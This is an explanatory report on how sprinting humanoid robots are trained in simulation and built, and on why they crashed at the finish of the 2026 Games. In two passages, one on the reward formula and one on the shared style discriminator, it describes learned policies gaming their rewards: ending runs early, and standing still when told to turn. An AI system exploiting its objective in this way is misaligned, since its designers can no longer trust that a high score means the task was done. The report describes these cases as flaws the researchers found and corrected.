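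Wang said only that it "may" happen by mid-year. Taken literally, that can't be checked, because it would not have been false even if it had never happened. It is more useful to treat the forecast as a claim that the result was likely by about the end of June. The result came in August, so he was too early by less than two months. Against the looser deadline of "this year", he was right with four months to spare.

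Wang Chuang of AgiBot did better with his forecast of October 2025. He gave the 2026 Games as his deadline, without hedging, and a robot beat Bolt's time on their opening day. That deadline helped him, since the Games ended almost two months after the middle of the year. But he also had less evidence than Wang Xingxing. At the time, the fastest humanoid over 100 metres averaged less than half of Bolt's speed, and neither MirrorMe nor Unitree had shown a robot running at 10 metres per second.

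## How does a robot learn to sprint?

Sprinting robots learn to run mostly in computer simulation, through a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. Thousands of simulated copies of a robot try to run, a formula scores their movements, and an algorithm adjusts the control software so that high-scoring movements become more common. The trained software, called a policy, turns the robot's sensor readings into commands for its joints many times a second. Engineers then load the policy onto the real robot.

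X-Humanoid, the Beijing centre that built Tiangong Ultra, has described only in outline how it trained the robot. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University, gives much more detail, including the reward formula, the computing time and the methods that failed. The humanoid it describes is 1.8 metres tall and ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, more than five seconds slower than Tiangong Ultra.

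### The training loop

Huang and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on each of eight graphics cards, or 32,768 in all. Every simulated robot repeats the same cycle:

1. The policy receives readings from the robot's body and a command, such as a forward speed of 5 metres per second.
2. It sends back a target angle for each joint.
3. The simulator calculates how the robot moves as a result.
4. A formula turns the outcome into a number, the reward.

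After a short time, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, and all the robots continue with the new version. The full training run had 10,000 rounds of adjustment and took about 15 hours.

The Noetix robot has 17 motorised joints, ten of them in the legs. Fifty times a second, its policy receives 63 numbers. Seven make up the command: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and four that mark the skill required (standing, turning on the spot, walking or running). The other 56 give the torso's tilt and rotation, the angle and speed of every joint, and the target angles from the previous control step. The policy also uses the last ten sets of readings, which span a fifth of a second. It has no camera and no measurement of the robot's actual speed, so it has to infer speed from the movements of the joints and torso.

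The policy does not control the motors directly. At each joint, a simple controller turns the target angle into a torque, or turning force:

torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint speed

K_p works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. K_d damps the movement so that the joint doesn't overshoot.

The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.8 × (task + penalties) + 0.2 × style

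The task part mostly rewards matching the commanded speed and running in the right direction, with a bonus for forward speed. The penalties apply when the robot puts its feet less than 20 centimetres apart, lets a foot slide, pushes a joint to its limit, moves jerkily or uses a lot of motor power. The style part depends on how closely the movement resembles a human's.

Small details of this formula matter because the algorithm exploits any loophole in it. Huang and colleagues found that when the style score could be negative, the policy learned to end its runs early, because that stopped negative scores from accumulating. They changed the formula so that the style score was never negative.

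The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. During training, the policy adds random variation to its target angles, so the simulated robots try slightly different movements in similar situations. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a robot can expect from its current situation. PPO makes a movement more likely if it earns more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it earns less.

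"Proximal" means that each new version of the policy stays close to the last one. The trials all come from the old version, so they don't reliably show how a very different one would behave. In the Noetix training, making a successful movement more than 20 per cent more likely in one round did not further improve the score that PPO maximises. Without such a limit, a few lucky strides could change the policy so much that most of the robots fell over.

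PPO also counts future rewards, but reduces their value by 1 per cent for each step ahead, so a reward one second (50 steps) away still counts for about 60 per cent of its full value. A stride that gains speed but leads to a fall half a second later therefore scores badly overall.

Commanding an untrained policy to sprint at full speed does not work well, so engineers usually raise the commanded speed gradually. Huang and colleagues raised it to 5.5 metres per second in training. They also started a fifth of the simulated runs with a pose and speed taken from recordings of human movement, so that the robots practised fast running from the beginning.

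*SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the gradual approach helps. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology and Hunan University, trained a policy for Unitree's small G1 humanoid. In simulation, the G1 reached 5.96 metres per second when the commanded speed rose gradually during training, but only 4.48 when it had to attempt every speed from the start.

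Wei and colleagues also gave their critic information that the policy lacked, such as the robot's true speed. The critic is needed only during training, so the real robot can run without this information. When they removed the extra information from training, the top speed fell to 5.46 metres per second.

### From the simulator to the track

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, the motors may respond later, and the weight may sit a few centimetres from its position in the simulator. A policy that relies on the simulator's exact physics can make the real robot fall within a few steps.

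Engineers deal with this by varying the physics during training. In the Noetix simulations, the mass of the robot's body varied by up to 5 kilograms either way and its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. The motors responded up to 20 milliseconds late. Every 5 to 10 seconds the simulator shoved the robot, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second. A policy that stays upright under all these conditions has a good chance of working on the real robot. Huang and colleagues loaded theirs onto the robot without further training.

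This kind of transfer has improved since Cassie set its 100-metre record in 2022. Crowley and colleagues trained Cassie with PPO too, and varied the friction and the centre of mass. In simulation it could run at 5 metres per second and finish in about 22 seconds. The real robot could not run that fast without falling, so they commanded it to run at 4 metres per second, and its three successful attempts took about 24 to 27 seconds.

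The G1 lost much less speed between simulation and reality than Cassie did. With a target speed of 6 metres per second, it averaged 5.96 in simulation and 5.91 in reality, a difference of less than 1 per cent. But the two robots are very different machines, and the G1's gap could be larger at 11 metres per second.

### What goes wrong at speed

Huang and colleagues identified three problems that are mild or absent at walking pace but serious in a sprint. They tested a remedy for each by training one policy with it and another without it, then comparing the two in simulation.

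Above about 4 metres per second, the shock of each landing shakes the whole robot, and this vibration dominates the sensor readings. The policy must infer from those readings where the robot is in its stride and when the next foot will land. A basic neural network, which receives the last ten sets of readings as one long list, is bad at this.

The remedy was an attention module, the kind of component language models use to relate the words in a text to one another. Here it relates the ten sets of readings and condenses them into a short summary of how the body is moving. The resulting network was slightly smaller than the basic one, so size does not explain its better performance.

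When commanded to run at 6.5 metres per second, the robot levelled off at about 6.0 with the basic network and reached 6.5 with the attention network. It also reached 6.5 with three other designs for handling past readings. The attention network was clearly better only in bends, where the robot ran circles about twice as wide with two of the other designs and fell over with the third. Huang and colleagues credit the robot's straight-line speed mainly to the reward and the gradual increase in commands.

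Engineers usually teach a robot to steer by rewarding it for turning at the commanded rate. In a sprint, however, the torso twists left and right to balance the legs, even when the robot runs straight. Rewarding a turning rate of zero therefore penalises a movement the robot needs. In training, the policy either slowed down to reduce the twisting or stopped steering.

Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction in which the robot was travelling instead. The sideways pushes from the left and right feet largely cancel out over a full stride, so the direction of travel changes much more slowly than the direction in which the torso points. The new reward is:

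reward = exp(−E/σ²) − βE, where E = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction it should take, and exp(x) means e^x. The constants are σ = 0.7 and β = 0.1. If the robot is 10 degrees off course, E is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, and the reward is 0.97.

| Direction error θ | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.134 | 0.75 |
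| 90° | 1 | 0.03 |
| 180° | 2 | −0.18 |

Small wobbles barely reduce the robot's reward, but running at right angles to the target direction loses nearly all of it. The −βE term matters most for large errors, where the exponential is almost flat and on its own would give nearly the same reward for a bad direction and a slightly worse one. Below 2 metres per second, where the torso's swing is less of a problem, the formula goes back to rewarding the turning rate.

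The new reward made the robot turn much more tightly. At 6.5 metres per second, a robot that perfectly followed a command to turn at 20 degrees per second would run in a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The robot trained with the new reward turned with a radius of 24.2 metres, compared with 146.7 metres for the one trained with the usual reward. The bends of a standard athletics track have a radius of about 36.5 metres, so the robot trained with the usual reward would have run off the track. The one trained with the new reward also leaned more than 13 degrees into the turn, although it was not explicitly rewarded for leaning.

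To make the robot move like a person, Huang and colleagues used one style reward for every skill. The reward comes from adversarial motion priors, a technique from computer animation. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell recordings of human movement from the simulated robot's movements. The policy earns the reward when the discriminator rates its movement as human.

A single discriminator trained on all four skills can check only whether a movement looks like something a person does, not whether it fits the command. People also stand still, so a robot that stood almost still when told to turn on the spot kept a good style score. In the simulation it turned at 0.08 radians per second instead of 0.6 and had both feet on the ground 97 per cent of the time.

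With a separate discriminator for each skill, the robot turned at 0.59 radians per second and stepped about as often as the people in the recordings. Its running was also 18 per cent closer to the human examples on the paper's measure. With the shared discriminator, the robot could already stand, walk and run, and failed only at turning on the spot.

A robot that only has to run 100 metres in a straight line doesn't need to take tight bends or turn on the spot. In that race, the problem that slows the robot is the impact of its feet, and solving it added about half a metre per second. The other two remedies are more useful to a robot that also has to run 400 metres or walk to the start line by itself.

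### The 14-second run

These comparisons were all in simulation. There is much less evidence from the real robot, mainly a timed 100 metres. Huang and colleagues measured the distance on an athletics track with a tape and took the time from video. The robot finished in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. It was a lighter version of the machine, weighing 60 kilograms instead of 70, with the same motors.

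The result is slightly odd, because the robot was commanded to run at only 7.0 metres per second. If it started from a standstill and never exceeded that speed, it would need more than 14.3 seconds. If it accelerated as well as Usain Bolt, it would have to reach about 7.9 metres per second to finish in 14 seconds. Either the robot ran well above the commanded speed, which the bonus for forward speed may have encouraged, or it was already moving when the timing began. Rounding the time to a whole second could also explain part of the difference.

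Huang and colleagues used the same method on a smaller humanoid, 1.36 metres tall and weighing 40 kilograms. It took 22 seconds, so the method works on more than one machine, although the two robots have similar joints.

Neither robot could tolerate much disturbance at full speed. In simulation, the larger one recovered from every shove of 1 metre per second when running at 5.5 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from only 56 per cent of backward shoves and 72 per cent of sideways ones.

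### What the robots take from human runners

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples, and Cassie was trained without any. Crowley and colleagues rewarded it for keeping to a set rhythm, then searched in simulation for the best step rate and the best share of time for each foot to spend in the air. They had expected quick steps to work best at high speed, but long, infrequent ones, rather like a human runner's, worked better in simulation.

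Recordings of human movement can eliminate much of that search, because they give the algorithm a rough example of a good stride. Huang and colleagues used 268 seconds of motion capture, adapted to the robot's proportions, to calculate the style score and to set the starting poses of some simulated runs.

Wei and colleagues got by with 14 seconds of walking, jogging and running, in five sequences. The fastest was at only 3.4 metres per second, so they had to extend the pattern to higher speeds. Running is repetitive, and the angle of each joint rises and falls in a regular rhythm. They broke this rhythm down into simple waves and trained a network to reproduce the waves at any step rate, including rates faster than those in the recordings. This gives a reference angle for each of ten important joints at every moment. The policy then has to learn only a correction:

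target angle = reference angle + α × correction

The constant α sets how large the corrections can be. The policy learns quickly because it starts from a plausible stride. Training it to run at 6 metres per second took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics card. A version that instead used adversarial motion priors took 37 hours to learn to run at up to 5 metres per second, and did not learn to run at 6.

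Olkin, Compton and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used even less human data. In *Chasing Autonomy* (March 2026), they started from one stride by one runner and mirrored it for the other leg. A human stride doesn't quite suit a robot, because its proportions and weight distribution are different. So they had a computer search for the closest movement that obeyed the laws of physics for the G1, with no slipping while a foot was on the ground and no force from the ground while both feet were in the air. By shortening the step and repeating the search, they turned the single stride into a library of gaits from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second.

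Their reward uses an idea from control theory, a Lyapunov function. This is a single number V that measures how far the robot is from the reference movement. The policy earns more when V is small, and pays a penalty whenever

dV/dt + λV > 0

where dV/dt is the rate at which V is changing and λ is a constant. In other words, being close to the reference is not enough. The error also has to shrink at a minimum rate.

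In simulation, the G1 kept to a commanded speed much better with the corrected library than with the original human movement. At 3.2 metres per second, the average error fell from 0.25 to 0.08 metres per second. The human stride was still a useful starting point, because without it the computer could not find a workable gait above 3 metres per second. The real G1 reached 3.3 metres per second on a treadmill, ran more than 250 metres outdoors without stopping, and dodged obstacles at around 2 metres per second.

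*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used no human recordings and built on the robot's own walk. It started with a finished walking policy, which it left unchanged. The policy contains an internal clock that sets the rhythm of the steps, and running this clock at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times its normal rate produced four versions of the walk. A second network learned to blend these versions at each speed, and a third learned to make corrections. The reward was higher when the legs behaved like springs, compressing on landing and then pushing the robot into the air.

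This worked better than continuing to train the walking policy at higher speeds, which left the robot stepping on the spot. But GaitSpan is about moving smoothly from a walk to a run, not sprinting. Its commanded speeds reached 2.2 metres per second in training and 2.5 in tests, a gentle jog. It also used a different learning algorithm, FastSAC, which stores past trials and learns from them repeatedly.

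Human examples seem to help a robot learn quickly and move naturally, but little evidence suggests that they raise its top speed. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for staying close to the human pattern, the simulated G1 ran slightly faster, at 6.06 metres per second instead of 5.96, but moved much less like a human. Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained on human recordings used more energy than GaitSpan at most speeds. It also had both feet off the ground at once when it should have been walking.

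Some researchers therefore use imitation only where it helps. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues taught one robot five gaits but rewarded it for imitating human movement only in the steady ones, such as walking and goose-stepping.

Imitation also becomes harder as the robot gets faster. Huang and colleagues report that above the speeds they tested on the real robot, the simulated robot stopped running like a human, lowered its body and exaggerated its arm swing. They had no recordings of how a robot should move at those speeds. Tiangong Ultra may also have moved away from a human style. In Phoenix TV's *天工机器人百米赛是如何跑出8.86秒的？* (2026), X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, said that his team had made the robot run with its body lower to reduce resistance. Sport scientists told AsiaOne that the robot had not beaten Bolt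 by running like a human.

### How much the winning team has disclosed

None of the published methods comes close to the speeds in Beijing.

| Source | Human movement used | Robot | Fastest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | None | Booster T1 and K1, Unitree G1 | 2.5, highest command in tests |
| Olkin and colleagues | One stride | Unitree G1 | 3.3, on a treadmill |
| Crowley and colleagues | None | Cassie | About 4, average over 100 m |
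| Wei and colleagues | 14 seconds | Unitree G1 | 5.9, average at a steady command |
| Huang and colleagues | 268 seconds | Noetix humanoid | 7.14, average over 100 m |
| Global Times | Not disclosed | Tiangong Ultra | 11.57, average over 100 m |

Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives a winning time of 8.64 seconds, an average speed of 11.57 metres per second. This is 62 per cent higher than the Noetix average of 7.14 metres per second. A robot running at the Noetix average from the start would still have had 38 metres to run when Tiangong Ultra finished.

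Most of what X-Humanoid has said about its training comes from interviews with Jack Guo, the engineer who leads development of Tiangong Ultra. The robot came to the Games with three running programs trained in simulation, according to KSL's *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (2026), a Reuters story. One was well tested, while the other two were faster in theory but less proven. The robot used a different program in each round and ran faster each time. Between races, the engineers returned to their test site, pushed the faster programs harder and adjusted the steering and running controls.

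So at least some of the improvement during the Games probably came from software. It is hard to say how much, because the engineers also repaired the robots between rounds, and a better start would have helped too.

In 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), Guo also said his team had reworked its algorithms for high-speed running and tuned them for each event. They concentrated on acceleration for the 100 metres and on running fast through the bends for the 400 and 1,500 metres. Crowley and colleagues had specialised Cassie in a similar way. They removed turning and sideways movement from its training so the network only had to learn to run straight. The resulting policy could not stand still, so they had to switch to a separate one before the start and after the finish.

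Programs "trained in simulation" very likely come from reinforcement learning, and X-Humanoid's other work supports this. The centre has published training code for its Tiangong robots, and the *Gait Training and Deployment Guide* from UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker that has invested in the centre, describes that code. It rewards a policy for moving in a human style and for keeping a regular step rhythm, and it lets engineers test the policy in a second simulator before they try it on a robot.

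*Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes similar training for a related robot, Tiangong 2.0 Pro, which had to carry boxes. The training used PPO, 4,096 simulated robots and a single graphics card, and the policy worked on the real robot without further training. The sprinting programs may well come from similar methods, but X-Humanoid does not seem to have disclosed the reward it used for the sprint, how much computing the training took, or whether the robot learned from human recordings.

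The interviews also give little detail about how the robot stayed in its lane, which it had to do without a human driver. A policy like Noetix's cannot do this alone, because it receives no camera images and only follows commands for speed and direction. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) explains how a team that raced a G1 at the same Games did it. One onboard computer found the lane in images from a camera in the robot's head and calculated a forward speed and a turning rate. A second computer ran the policy that carried out these commands.

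Running makes both parts of this harder. The head shakes, so the software had to steady the images before it could use them. A robot can also use the movement of its legs to estimate how far it has travelled, but only while a foot is on the ground. The team used motion sensors to estimate the distance covered while both feet were in the air.

Tiangong Ultra's advantage over the published robots may come more from its body than from its training. At the Noetix robot's top speed, its hip and knee motors were working at about 99 per cent of their torque limits. When Huang and colleagues relaxed those limits in simulation, the same training method produced a faster robot.

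## What makes the robots fast, and why did they crash at the finish?

A running robot's speed depends on how quickly its motors can turn its joints, how long its legs are, and how hard it can push in the short time each foot is on the ground. The makers of the fastest 2026 sprinters fitted stronger motors and cut weight, and Honor also lengthened its robot's legs. Stopping was a lower priority. A robot running at 12 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes quite hard, but a padded wall stood close behind the finish line.

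### Joint speed and leg length

An actuator is the motor, gears and electronics that drive one joint. Its two most important limits are torque and speed. Huang and colleagues give both for the leg joints of the Noetix robot, which ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. The peak torque is 330 newton-metres. The no-load speed, which is how fast the joint turns when nothing resists it, is 19.15 radians per second, or about three full turns per second.

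While a foot is on the ground, the leg swings over it like a spoke of a wheel and carries the hip forward. If the leg is straight and the torso stays upright, the robot's speed is roughly

v = ω × L

where ω is the speed of the hip joint in radians per second and L is the length of the leg. If the Noetix robot's legs are 0.9 metres long, half its height, its no-load speed would correspond to 17.2 metres per second, far beyond Bolt's peak.

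No robot can run at that speed, because a motor at its no-load speed has no torque left to push with. In the simplest model of an electric motor, the available torque falls in a straight line as the joint speeds up:

available torque = peak torque × (1 − joint speed / no-load speed)

At the Noetix robot's average speed of 7.14 metres per second, the hip turns at about 7.9 radians per second and can still produce 193 newton-metres of torque, or 59 per cent of its peak. At 12 metres per second, it could produce only about 100 newton-metres. These figures are rough because real motors often maintain their peak torque up to a certain speed before it drops.

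The same formula shows how fast the joints of other robots had to turn:

| Robot | Leg length (m) | Running speed (m/s) | Joint speed needed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix humanoid | 0.9 (assumed) | 7.14 | 7.9 |
| Unitree H1, modified | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Honor's Lightning, with its April legs | 0.95 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Honor's Lightning, with its August legs | 1.05 | 14.5 | 13.8 |

Longer legs let a robot run faster with the same joint speed. The H1's joints, turning at 12.5 radians per second, would carry a robot with 1.05-metre legs at 13.1 metres per second instead of 10. But the motors need enough torque to move the longer legs.

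### Torque, weight and heat

Gravity pulls a runner down all the time, but the legs can push back only while a foot is on the ground. If each foot is down for half the time between one step and the next, it must push up with twice the runner's weight on average. Tiangong Ultra weighs 55 kilograms, according to 快科技, so each leg would have to push with about 1,080 newtons on average. If the knee is bent so that this force passes 20 centimetres from the joint, the knee motor must supply an average of about 216 newton-metres, and more in the middle of the step.

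When the robot runs faster, its body passes over its foot sooner, so the foot has less time to push against the ground. *Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots*, an essay on the physics of running machines, explains that shorter ground contact requires more torque at the knee, while swinging the leg faster or taking longer steps requires more torque and power at the hip.

This fits what happened to the Noetix robot, which ran short of torque long before it ran short of joint speed. At its top speed on the track, its hip and knee motors were close to their torque limits and its ankles were at about 90 per cent of theirs, but by the spoke formula its hips were turning at well under half their no-load speed.

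Weight in the legs is a particular problem because the motors have to swing it back and forth. A part's resistance to being swung is its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the hip. One kilogram at an ankle 0.9 metres below the hip is therefore as hard to swing as nine kilograms 0.3 metres below it, so designers put heavy motors high in the leg. Lengthening a leg from 0.95 to 1.05 metres without changing its mass makes it about 22 per cent harder to swing.

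The torque needed to swing a leg back and forth through the same angle rises with the square of the step rate, so stepping 20 per cent more often requires 44 per cent more torque.

Torque also produces heat:

heat per second = (torque / K_m)²

Doubling a motor's torque quadruples the heat it produces. Honor used liquid cooling to remove that heat, with a pump that moves more than four litres a minute, an engineer said in Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026). If the coolant behaves like water and warms by 10°C as it passes the motors, a flow of four litres a minute carries away about 2.8 kilowatts of heat.

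Cooling probably matters much more in a 50-minute half marathon than in a nine-second sprint, because a motor can absorb a lot of heat before it gets too hot. Battery capacity also matters little in a sprint, since a robot using 10 kilowatts for nine seconds would need only 25 watt-hours, less than half of what a typical laptop battery holds. The difficulty is delivering the energy fast enough. In the simple motor model, a Noetix leg joint produces at most about 1.6 kilowatts, at half its no-load speed.

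### How the makers rebuilt their robots

Honor changed its robot's body the most, or at least disclosed the most about it. Lightning was 1.69 metres tall at the half marathon in April. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, told Fortune that the team had modelled it on outstanding human athletes and given it legs of about 95 centimetres. EqualOcean reports that Honor reached this length by moving the joints' pivot points. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that Honor added another 10 centimetres for the August Games.

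Gao Shiming, who is in charge of perception for Honor's robots, told 央视新闻 that the team also changed the ratio of thigh to shin, lightened the internal structure, and increased the torque and response speed of the joints. These changes would help offset the extra effort of swinging a longer leg. He said that for the 100 metres the team also put a camera on the hip, the part of the body that swings least, so the robot could see its lane clearly. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026) reports that Honor developed the cooling system with Lens Technology, a supplier of phone parts.

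X-Humanoid redesigned parts of Tiangong Ultra's torso and waist to make the robot lighter and easier to move at speed, its engineer Guo said in AsiaOne. The robot also got better motors and a wider range of movement. Guo told 新京报 that joint torque and speed had risen substantially since 2025 and that the electrical parts had become more reliable. He gave no figures, so the motors' share of the improvement is unknown.

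Unitree took the simpler approach of removing parts. The H1 ran in April without its head or hands, and NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint* says this was to reduce weight. Noetix also took 10 kilograms off its robot for the timed run, which reduced the upward force the legs had to supply by 14 per cent.

### Are they still humanoid?

Comparing a machine's speed with Bolt's is worthwhile only if the machine runs on two legs and is about the size of a person, since a motorbike can beat him over 100 metres. Tiangong Ultra, at 1.8 metres and 55 kilograms, meets that standard, and so does Lightning.

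A missing head makes little difference, since a head doesn't help drive a runner forward. Removing the arms would matter more, because arms help balance the twisting of the body. But an armless robot would still have to solve the main problem of running, which is staying upright while pushing off one foot at a time.

Honor gave Lightning longer legs, which may explain why its semi-final time beat Bolt's. By the spoke formula, its peak speed of 14.5 metres per second would have been about 13.1 with the old legs and the same joint speed. That would add roughly 0.7 seconds over 100 metres, raising its semi-final time from 8.94 seconds to about 9.67, slightly slower than Bolt. This probably overstates the advantage of longer legs, because the motors could have swung shorter ones faster.

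Even so, a sprinter could have legs as long as Lightning's new ones. A person's hips are usually a little over halfway up the body, so Bolt, who is 1.95 metres tall, probably has legs about a metre long. Lightning is shorter but has legs of roughly the same length. The change seems fair when comparing running times, although no human athlete could change their leg length between April and August.

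For other purposes the robots are much less like people, because they have no muscles or tendons and their makers tuned them for athletics events. A fast time is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot would do the other things a person can do with the same body.

### How the running compares with Bolt's

In a story carried by AsiaOne, Reuters journalists compared video of Tiangong Ultra's 9.39-second heat with Bolt's race in Berlin. The robot appeared to take more than 50 steps, while Bolt took 41. It also stood still for almost a second at the start, apparently because it had failed to register the signal.

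These counts give average step length and step rate. The table uses 50 steps and 8.4 seconds in motion for the robot. Bolt's time excludes his reaction time.

| | Bolt, 2009 | Tiangong Ultra, 9.39-second heat |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 41 | More than 50 |
| Time in motion (s) | 9.43 | About 8.4 |
| Average step length (m) | 2.44 | Less than 2.00 |
| Average step rate (steps per second) | 4.3 | About 6 or more |
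| Average speed while moving (m/s) | 10.6 | About 11.9 |

The robot's steps were at least 18 per cent shorter than Bolt's, but it took them at least 35 per cent more often. Its smaller size explains only part of the difference in step length, since its average step was at most 1.11 times its height, while Bolt's was 1.25 times his.

Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, told AsiaOne that the gait seemed to reflect what the motors do best rather than an attempt to copy human sprinting. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, suggested that short steps help the robot balance, because it would fall if its stride became too wide. Both explanations may be right. A foot that lands far in front of the body also acts as a brake, and a robot that takes six steps a second has more chances to correct a wobble than one that takes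 four.

Motors make such a high step rate easier to reach. A muscle can only pull, so a person needs one muscle to bend a joint and another to straighten it. An electric motor can turn the joint in both directions. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid lab at the South Korean university KAIST, said that motors and gearboxes also produce power faster. Humans have their own advantage, since their ankles, knees and hips absorb energy on landing and return some of it in the next push.

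The robot was at its worst at the start. It began upright, while Bolt pushed off from a crouch against starting blocks. A runner who speeds up has to lean forward, or the push from the feet will tip the body over backwards. For a steady acceleration a, the lean from the vertical is given by

tan θ = a/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second every second. Bolt's initial acceleration of about 9.7 corresponds to a lean of 45 degrees. A robot that leaned only 15 degrees could manage about 2.6. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University who also works with USA Track and Field, thought that starting blocks could make the robots a lot faster.

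Hunter also estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra, but the real gap was probably smaller. Judging by the curve fitted to his race, Bolt passed five metres about 1.3 seconds after the gun. If the robot was 1.8 seconds behind him, it would have had to run the other 95 metres in about 6.3 seconds, an average of 15 metres per second. That is faster than the highest peak speed any maker seems to have published, Honor's 14.5 metres per second.

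The robot had a clear advantage at the end of the race. Bolt slowed by about 3 per cent over the last 20 metres, but the video shows Tiangong Ultra holding its highest speed to the line. Its motors don't tire as muscles do, and nine seconds is probably too short for heat to slow them.

### Into the wall

The first crash happened before the Games began, when a robot warming up at the arena ran off the track, hit some equipment and buckled at the waist. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies it as a Unitree H1 and puts the accident near the finish line. 快科技 reported that the robot had failed to slow down for a bend and hit a padded electrical box, with sparks flying from its waist.

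On the opening night, most of the 100-metre runners hit the padded wall behind the finish and one caught fire, according to Scientific American. Three days later, Tiangong Ultra won its semi-final, hit a thick mat and collapsed with a small fire in its torso. A robot in the other semi-final broke apart, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing*. AP reported that several robots in the final, including the champion, hit the barrier and that staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. Staff took almost all the runners away on stretchers.

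Padding gives only limited protection. A robot running at 12 metres per second hits the wall as fast as if it had fallen 7.3 metres. If the mat compresses by half a metre, the robot slows at an average of nearly 15 times the acceleration due to gravity. The waist has to hold the upper body to the legs under that load, which may be why some robots broke there. The teams don't seem to have explained the fires, but a crushed battery or a torn power cable could cause one.

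### How much room does a robot need to stop?

The distance needed to stop from a speed v at a steady braking rate a is

distance = v² / (2a)

A robot running at 12 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 144/10, or 14.4 metres, and 2.4 seconds to stop. The lean formula also applies to braking, but the robot has to lean backwards.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Backward lean | Distance from 12 m/s (m) | Distance from 14.5 m/s (m) |
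|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17° | 24.0 | 35.0 |
| 5 | 27° | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 39° | 9.0 | 13.1 |

Any delay in braking adds to these distances. A robot running at 12 metres per second that takes 0.3 seconds to detect that it has crossed the line travels another 3.6 metres before it begins to brake.

The robot also has to shift from leaning forward to leaning backward without falling, and it can do this only by placing its feet further in front of its body. It can't stop in one step. In a standard model that treats the body as an upside-down pendulum, a foot has to land v√(h/g) ahead of the body to stop it, where v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 12 metres per second, with a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, that distance is 3.6 metres, far beyond the reach of the robot's leg. So the robot must spread the braking over a dozen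 or more steps and keep its balance in each one.

Each of those steps needs extra torque, at a speed where the motors may have almost none to spare. The Noetix robot had difficulty recovering from backward shoves while running at 6.5 metres per second, which suggests how hard braking is, since a backward shove and a braking step both slow the robot down. A robot could brake gently at first and harder as it slowed, but it would need more room to stop.

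Cassie's Guinness record required a safe stop, but stopping was much easier for Cassie because it ran at about 4 metres per second. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot running at 12 metres per second needs nine times as much room at the same braking rate.

Neither the organisers nor the teams seem to have published the distance between the finish line and the wall. X-Humanoid's developers told Yicai that the wall was too close for the robots to slow down in time, and that it was there to protect the spectators. They said that their robots could slow down and stay on their feet in training. They also said they could repair any damage by replacing parts.

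*人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, attributes the crashes more to the robots themselves. It explains that a robot at full speed leans so far forward that braking hard would make it fall on its face, so its software prioritizes balance over slowing down. The robot also starts braking only when its sensors detect the finish line, when the wall is already very close.

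Human runners, by contrast, begin to adjust their pace one or two seconds before the finish, according to the same article. That is doubtful for a top-level sprint. At his speed, Bolt would have been about 24 metres from the line with two seconds left, and he still averaged 12.05 metres per second over the last 20 metres. Sprinters normally run through the line and slow down afterwards, which is also what the robots needed to do.

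The rules gave the teams little reason to prevent the crashes. A robot's time counted as soon as it crossed the line, and hitting the wall did not affect its place. 人民網日本語版 describes the wall as an accepted way of stopping. Gao Dawei, an engineer with the Tianxiao team, which also raced X-Humanoid's robots, said that his team had compromised to get the most performance out of the machine. He did not say what the team had given up, but it was most likely controlled braking.

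One robot may have stopped without crashing. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026) reports that Lightning ran the final in 8.83 seconds and then stood firmly in place. If so, it stayed on its feet after a run only 0.19 seconds slower than the winner's. AP's "almost all" allows for such an exception. But the report reads like an advertisement and promotes Honor's Magic9 products. It also doesn't say whether Lightning slowed down by itself or hit the padding first.

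The accounts from X-Humanoid and People's Daily Online are compatible, because a robot that can stop in training, with plenty of space and perhaps at a lower speed, may still be unable to stop in the few metres behind a finish line. A test with a longer run-off would show how much the wall contributed to the crashes. Until a team publishes a full-speed run with a measured stopping distance, the only evidence that the robots can brake is their makers' claims.

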